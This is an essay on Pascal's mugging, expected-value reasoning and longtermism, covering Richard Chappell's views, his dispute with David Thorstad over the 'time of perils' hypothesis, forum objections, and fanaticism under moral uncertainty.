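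In practice, Chappell diversifies his giving. In the same post, he reports giving $1,000 to the Shrimp Welfare Project, although he presumes that longtermist projects have a higher expected value. He finds spreading his donations psychologically comforting, and thinks it is easier to support long shots if they aren't all you support. He concedes in a footnote that concentrating his donations may technically have greater expected value. Elsewhere, he has suggested dividing one's giving into three buckets, for reducing suffering, for reliably increasing what humanity can do, and for "high-impact long-shots". This is a sensible way to pursue several aims, but it limits how far we follow expected value, and that limit doesn't come from expected value itself.

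A utilitarian has another reason to spend less than 99.9% on safety. The best safety projects get funded first, so each extra billion dollars will probably achieve less than the one before, and starving people can't build a safer future. This could justify a much smaller budget than the fanatic's, though perhaps still a much larger one than most people would accept.

The case for spending something is much easier to make. Chappell points to an argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that reducing existential risk passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even if we count only people who are already alive. Our own rough calculation shows why. Suppose a programme reduces the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 1% to 0.999%. Among 340 million Americans, that saves 3,400 lives in expectation. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, so the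 programme would be worth about $34 billion to the United States alone.

### Made-up numbers

A common reply to critics who call worrying about AI "Pascalian" is that the probabilities aren't small. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that this misses their point. The critics may object to changing our behaviour, and especially our laws, based on subjective beliefs with no empirical track record. Pascal's original wager didn't require any evidence about God, and a critic may feel that arguments about superintelligence have the same fault. Raising the probability from one in a billion to 5% doesn't answer this objection if neither number is based on evidence.

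Chappell should take this seriously, because he defines a Pascalian gamble partly by whether the probability is made up, and he says his 1% is. The 1% falls outside his definition only because he also requires the probability to be tiny.

That requirement is reasonable because being unsure of a probability doesn't by itself lower it much. If you think a risk of 1% and a risk of one in a billion are equally likely, your overall credence in a catastrophe is still about 0.5%, which is more than enough to act on. A critic has to give some reason to put nearly all the weight on the low figure. The lack of a track record isn't such a reason, since it doesn't favour low estimates over high ones.

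In *Refusing to Quantify*, Chappell argues that rough estimates are better than none because we can't avoid making trade-offs. If we decline to put a number on something, we will go by what appeals to us emotionally, and things with little emotional appeal, like the suffering of shrimp, will count for nothing. Likewise, a government that refuses to estimate the risk from AI still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were zero.

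A commenter called titotal replied that a "quantified" analysis is often just a gut feeling with a number attached, and that preferring causes with strong evidence, such as randomised trials, is sensible. Chappell agreed that we shouldn't trust numbers blindly, and that discounting an estimate for weak evidence is a reasonable way to avoid doing so. He was objecting to people who say that such things can't be quantified even in principle. His objection is narrower than the post's title suggests, and it doesn't apply to many critics of AI risk.

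Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, denied that we have to choose between explicit and implicit estimates. We could suspend judgement about the overall consequences of our actions and decide on other grounds, such as other moral views we find plausible. This seems coherent, and it undermines the claim that refusing to quantify always amounts to counting something as zero. But it does little to justify ignoring AI. Most moral views imply that we should try to stop everyone from being killed, and anyone who follows them still has to judge whether the danger is serious enough to act on.

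*Good Judgment with Numbers* gives the more balanced version of Chappell's view, objecting to the assumption that we must either obey calculations blindly or ignore them. One of his targets is the philosopher Leif Wenar, who complained in *WIRED* that GiveWell publishes precise estimates while describing them as extremely rough. Chappell sees no contradiction, because a number can be someone's best guess without being a claim to certainty. He compares a calculation in favour of theft or murder to a "proof" that 1 = 0. You can be sure that the proof contains a mistake before you find it, and fairly confident, though less so, that the calculation has left something out.

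That gives him a principled way to resist muggers, but critics of AI risk can use it too. A critic who finds "AI may kill us all" about as believable as 1 = 0 would be using good judgement in distrusting any calculation that supports it. Chappell can reply that many people who know the subject well take the danger seriously, which isn't true of proofs that 1 = 0. The disagreement is then about AI, and calling the other side Pascalian doesn't help settle it.

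### One person's share

Even if the risk is 1%, you don't have a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe. You can add a little money or work to a large effort that may fail or prove unnecessary. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how quickly the probabilities can shrink and how little that helps.

The mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery also makes vaccines, and it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the only one that would work. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and gives the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real. That makes one in a quadrillion overall. But if humanity survives, a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which comes to about ten quadrillion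 lives:

10^16 lives × 10^-15 = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct at some later point anyway. The mugger agrees to divide the pint's value by 100, which still leaves it worth a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days. The mugger mistakenly says 200, and Pascal buys the drink.

Bostrom's mugger needed magic powers, but this one relies on published estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable. As he leaves, he warns Pascal that every action has some minute chance of causing or preventing extinction, so Pascal will have to weigh these chances for the rest of his life. If Pascal drives past an embassy, for example, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop near the embassy might have soothing blue packaging that makes future politicians less rash. The mugger doubts that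 the two possibilities cancel out exactly, and the "many muggers" response has the same weakness. He adds that Pascal may have to commit murder. Chappell's advice to distrust flimsy calculations is aimed at conclusions like this one.

A donor to AI safety has better odds than Pascal in the pub, but the odds can still be very low. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would reduce existential risk by at least 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, $1,000 reduces it by 1 in 100 billion. That is 10,000 times the probability in the pub example, but a tenth of the probability that Lewis thought was reasonably Pascalian.

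A career may do much more. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that one person working on AI safety reduces the risk by about 50 in a million at most. He considered it Pascalian to devote a whole career to such a chance, though not to spend a little time on it. Someone replied that the same 1 in 20,000 chance of winning a lottery wouldn't normally seem Pascalian if the ticket was good value. Together, the two estimates imply that one career could reduce the risk by as much as $5 billion of spending would. They don't strictly contradict each other, since one is a lower bound and the other an upper bound, but they show how little anybody knows about the size of these effects.

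Chappell's reply about voting deals with part of the problem. Small donations add up as votes do. A million donations of $1,000 make $1 billion, and if the whole billion is worth spending, the average donation is worth giving. It would be odd to approve of the total while dismissing each donation as a Pascal's mugging.

But the voters together are certain to decide the election, whereas on Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound there is a 99.999% chance that the donors' entire billion makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The asteroid case is closer in this respect, because the whole programme has only a one in a trillion chance of helping, but the astronomers have a robust model. A donor to AI safety who relies on the lower bound has no such evidence. Her probability is tiny, mostly guesswork, and could easily be wrong by orders of magnitude, so by Chappell's own test her gamble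 looks Pascalian.

Her best defence is that $1 billion is a small part of what humanity could do. If a serious worldwide effort could halve a 1% risk, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and she could see her donation as a share of that. Lewis's rule about dividing up risks would allow this. But the defence depends on the effort being likely to work, and Chappell says in a comment that he doesn't know enough about AI safety research to judge a disagreement about it.

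It also matters what else she could do with the money. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, her $1,000 gift to AI safety saves 0.08 lives in expectation on the lower bound, or one life for every $12,500. A government that values a life at $10 million would consider that a bargain. But GiveWell estimated in 2022 that donations for malaria nets save a life for about $5,500, so $1,000 spent on nets would save about 0.18 lives, and the evidence for that is far better. If she can also count the ten quadrillion future lives in Balfour's story, her gift to AI safety saves 100,000 lives in expectation, far more than the nets would.

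## The dispute with David Thorstad over the time of perils

Those ten quadrillion people can live only if humanity survives this century and about ten million more. The philosopher David Thorstad asked how valuable it is to reduce existential risk if later centuries are as dangerous as this one. He concluded that it is far less valuable than longtermists suppose, and that people who think the current danger is very high have the most trouble avoiding this conclusion.

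### Constant risk

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts with a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Thorstad sets the risk at 20%, a little above Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100.

At that risk, surviving this century is worth five centuries on average, this one and four more. Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. If *f* is 0.1, for example, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. The project raises our chance of survival by 0.2 × *f*, so its expected value is:

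0.2 × *f* × 5 centuries = *f* centuries

At a risk of 1% per century, surviving is worth 100 centuries, but the project raises our chance of survival by only 0.01 × *f*, so its value is still *f* centuries. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century.

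Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every century, forever, is worth five-ninths of the value of one century. In a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad considers that value might grow as people settle other planets, and lets the value of a century grow with the cube of the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20%, but 75 million times if it is 0.2%. Growth can therefore make safety work astronomically valuable, but mainly if the risk is low.

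One century is still worth a great deal. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, $1 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000. If each century counts as eight billion lives and the risk stays at 20% per century, the money saves 400,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $2,500. That is less than half of what it costs to save a life with malaria nets. Thorstad accepts that some safety work may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, but he disputes the claim that it is astronomically better than fighting poverty.

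### Why the risk might fall

The result changes under the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three, because humanity will probably die out before it reaches safety.

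He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do a lot to survive until Monday. The other faces the same risk for a year and would do better to enjoy whatever time is left.

Thorstad finds three reasons to expect the risk to fall weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, which Thorstad considers too vague to support a large and rapid fall. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and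 a superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth could presumably overpower a few colonists on Mars.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI will end the danger, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission for anyone who expects superintelligence. In his 2022 abstract he calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and in his conclusion he calls the arguments for it "inconclusive".

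### Ruling high stakes in

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) objects that neither verdict is enough. If you are 99% sure that humanity's future is short, the other 1% can still make its expected length enormous. To Chappell, Thorstad seems to decide which model of the future is probably true and then calculate expected value from that model alone. Chappell later named this the "best model fallacy". In our earlier example of three models, someone would commit it by taking the optimistic model's 0.01% as the risk and ignoring the gloomy model.

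In a 2010 paper, Ord and two co-authors discussed arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely. They pointed out that any such argument may contain a mistake, and that a mistake is often much more likely than the disaster is supposed to be. Chappell extends this point to arguments that the stakes are low.

Here is an example with our own numbers. In one model, the risk is 20% in every century, so surviving this century is worth five centuries. In the other, the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, so surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth 0.2 × *f* × 5, or *f* centuries, in the first model and 0.2 × *f* × 10,000, or 2,000*f* centuries, in the second. If you give the second model a credence of only 1%, it adds 20*f* to the value of the project while the first adds about *f*, so nearly all the value comes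 from a model that you think is almost certainly false. At a credence of 0.001%, the second model adds only 0.02*f*, and you can ignore it.

What you can ignore depends on how safe the later centuries are:

| Risk in each later century | Value if the hypothesis is true | Added at 1% credence | Added at 0.001% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000*f* | 20*f* | 0.02*f* |
| 1 in 1 million | 200,000*f* | 2,000*f* | 2*f* |
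| 1 in 10 million | 2 million *f* | 20,000*f* | 20*f* |

A credence of 0.001% is negligible in the first row but not in the last. Even Chappell's 1% isn't always enough to make the project's value astronomical. If this century's risk is 1%, as he estimates, the stakes in the first row fall to 100*f*, and a 1% credence adds only *f*, which doubles the project's value.

Chappell adds a proviso that equally high stakes on the other side could cancel the high stakes out. A commenter called TFD pointed out that many moderate harms could do the same, so you can't know that the expected value is high until you have considered the other possibilities too. Chappell agreed that we would ideally model all of them, but said that "as finite creatures, we need heuristics". He had described his rule as a point about how expected value works, but this reply makes it a heuristic, which is less secure.

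The proviso matters because a long, safe future could also be terrible. One way to end the time of perils would be to put everyone under the control of a single authority, which might be cruel. If a long, safe future were as likely to be terrible as wonderful, and equally extreme either way, reaching it would have no expected value however long it lasted. Chappell thinks many projects could do vast good without a comparable risk of vast harm, but his argument works only if preventing extinction is one of them.

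### The nontrivial probability gambit

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) accuses Chappell and other longtermists of giving an implausible claim a probability like 1% without substantial new evidence, then relying on the enormous stakes to support their conclusion.

Thorstad says anyone can argue this way, because there is no end to the high-stakes scenarios one can name. Somebody might tie up everyone in the future and make them listen to Christmas carols forever, or a dictator named Carol might torture all living things for a very long time. He thinks we should answer that these stories are absurdly improbable, rather than invent a benevolent dictator to balance Carol. He would readily give the Christmas carol scenario a probability below 10^-100.

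Thorstad doesn't claim that the time of perils is as silly as that, but he thinks it requires believing a lot at once. In the versions that produce the highest values, the risk is now 10% to 20% per century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or even a billion years without exception. Such a combination of strong claims has a tiny probability by default, and Thorstad wants to see arguments that raise it. He doesn't find it obvious that the probability is anywhere near 1%, or even 10^-15.

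Thorstad's last complaint is that longtermists make this move repeatedly. They may give a 1% probability to the time of perils, 1% to an enormous future population and 1% to a controversial moral theory, and each of these divides the expected value by 100. Suppose a project would be 10^15 times better than its rivals if all the longtermist's assumptions were true. After seven such discounts it is only ten times better, and after eight it is worse. Eight discounts also reduce the probability to 10^-16, which is below the philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold of 5 × 10^-16 for ignoring a chance.

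This is a good reason to count the assumptions, but the discounts can simply be multiplied only if the assumptions are independent, and some are probably positively correlated. A civilisation spread over many stars would have a larger population and, as Thorstad partly concedes, would also be harder to destroy. Someone who becomes convinced that we will settle the stars should therefore raise their credence in both.

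### Who has to argue?

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He had used the 1% probability for the time of perils as an illustration and hadn't tried to show that it was correct. His point was that the argument depends on whether the probability is negligible, and Thorstad's 2022 paper had argued only that the hypothesis was unlikely.

Chappell is right that the paper doesn't supply the further step needed to move from "probably false" to a conclusion about expected value. David Mathers, a commenter who had thought that Thorstad obviously understood the need for this step, reread the paper and agreed that it didn't make the need clear. Thorstad did understand it, though, since in a 2022 forum reply he had accepted that even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. He told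 Chappell in December 2025 that he doesn't give his own probabilities in academic papers because he hasn't argued for them well enough, and that their disagreement isn't about elementary mistakes in multiplication.

Chappell and Thorstad disagree about who has to supply the argument. Thorstad thinks strong claims about the distant future start with trivial probabilities, so longtermists have to argue for raising them. Chappell calls this "stacking the deck", because people disagree about which claims are the strong ones. He takes Thorstad to be confident that nobody will settle other star systems in the next two thousand years, and he finds such confidence extremely implausible. He thinks whoever wants to change the other's mind has to offer a reason.

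That seems fair as a rule for conversation, but it gives no guidance on what credence to have. Chappell thinks the researcher Carl Shulman has made a good case that civilisation could become stable, and says he has nothing distinctive to add. So he relies on Shulman's argument and his own sense of what is credible for the question he says is decisive.

Others have tried to give better arguments. Mathers points out that the carols story is far more specific than the time of perils, and that people want to survive, so they will work towards a safe future but not towards endless carols. In a 2022 forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter argued that if the risk used to be low and is now high, a return to low risk is no stranger than permanent danger. Another replied that the risk might instead drift or oscillate, and that a short dangerous period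 followed by very low risk is only one of the ways it could fall. The first commenter conceded that such considerations, without further evidence, might justify a credence as low as 0.1%. In our table, that credence would add 2*f* in the first row and 2,000*f* in the last.

### How fast must the risk fall?

The commenter tobycrisford argued that both sides could be accused of overconfidence. A credence of 10^-20 in the time of perils sounds wildly overconfident. But humanity can last for a very long time only if the risk in most later centuries is minuscule, and being sure of that sounds overconfident too. Chappell suggested that the risk might be 1 in 1,000 in the 50th century and then halve every century. In reply, tobycrisford pointed out that it would then be about 10^-18 by the 100th century.

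Later the same day, tobycrisford withdrew the objection. The risk doesn't have to fall nearly so fast. Suppose that from the second century onwards, the risk in century *N* is 1/*N*, so that it is 1% in the 100th century and one in a million in the millionth. There is nothing overconfident about this, since a species that has lasted a million centuries is evidently hard to kill. The chance of surviving through century *N* is then also 1/*N*, and the expected number of centuries is:

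1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This sum has no upper limit, so the expected future is infinitely long. But the sum grows extremely slowly. If the future has to end after ten million centuries, as it does in Balfour's story, the total is only about 17. Halving the risk in each of those centuries would raise the total to about 7,100. The withdrawal was therefore right in principle, but it doesn't show that the stakes are astronomical in practice, because small differences in how the risk falls change the total so much.

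Vasco Grilo, another commenter, thinks that even if a vast future is fairly likely, our efforts may hardly affect its probability. A treaty that prevents a nuclear war this century does little for the distant future if the same rivalries cause another war in the next. Grilo expects that as futures get larger, our effect on their probability shrinks faster than their value grows. If it shrinks exponentially, the largest futures add almost nothing to the expected value of our efforts.

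Chappell answered that this is another conclusion from a single model. Averaging over models can make the chance of a long future much higher than your preferred model implies. For example, if the risk is a constant 20% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 1 in 5 billion. Giving 1% credence to the model in the first row of our table raises that chance to about 0.8%.

Grilo accepts the averaging but distrusts the weights. He imagines asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2, 20 or 200. If 60% choose 2, the correct answer, and the rest split equally between the other two, the average is 45.2. The seemingly modest choice to give every option substantial weight can thus produce an answer that anyone who knew the evidence would reject. Grilo also sees Pascal's mugging as a case of judging an offer's probability without regard to its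 size, a view close to Chappell's own answer to muggers.

Cluelessness is the more radical worry that we have no idea whether our actions make the distant future better or worse. Chappell replies that if you give some credence to models on which we are clueless and some to models on which, say, good institutions tend to help, the clueless models make no difference to the comparison and the others determine which action is better. Anthony DiGiovanni disagrees, arguing that picking one precise credence in such cases favours some considerations over others for no good reason, so leaving the credence indeterminate is less arbitrary. The forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* explains the idea with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Your credence that toothpaste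 comes next might be a range, such as 10% to 80%. Suppose, with our own numbers, that a project's long-run value is likewise anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000, and that a more hopeful model adds 10. The range becomes −990 to +1,010, so you still can't tell whether the project does more good than harm. Chappell's reply therefore works if a clueless person's expected value is exactly zero, but not if it is a wide range.

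### Uncertainty about fanaticism

If a small credence in a high-stakes model of the future can decide what we should do, perhaps a small credence in fanaticism can too. In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly behave like fanatics, even if they give it only a 1 in 10 billion chance of being true.

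To use our own example, suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1 in 10^15 chance of saving 10^30. You are 99% confident that you should ignore chances below one in a trillion, and 1% confident that you should maximise expected value. The gamble is worth nothing on the first view and 10^15 lives on the second. Weighting each view by your credence in it makes the gamble worth 10^13 lives, so you should let the 1,000 people die because of a theory you almost entirely reject.

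Someone who ignores tiny chances can object that the weighting treats uncertainty about theories the way expected value theory treats uncertainty about outcomes, when the dispute is about whether to follow expected value. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) presents it as a defect of such averaging that an improbable theory can take over, and proposes other ways to combine theories. One is to follow the median verdict, which in our example means saving the 1,000 people.

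Chappell applies his rule to models of the world, and it doesn't require him to apply it to theories of risk. He does compare it to arguments that we can ignore moral nihilism, the view that nothing matters, when deciding what to do. But nihilism is an unusually easy case because it doesn't favour any option, so even a slight credence in some other theory can settle the question. The view that we should ignore tiny chances has to be outweighed, because it gives us a reason to choose one option over another.

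But he also gives moral uncertainty as a reason not to spend nearly everything on existential risk. Averaging over moral theories, as in our example, would raise the budget instead. For moral uncertainty to limit spending, he needs a different way of combining theories, and a reason not to combine models of the future in the same way. He might say that the models disagree only about facts and can all measure value in the same units, whereas it is far from clear that rival moral theories can.
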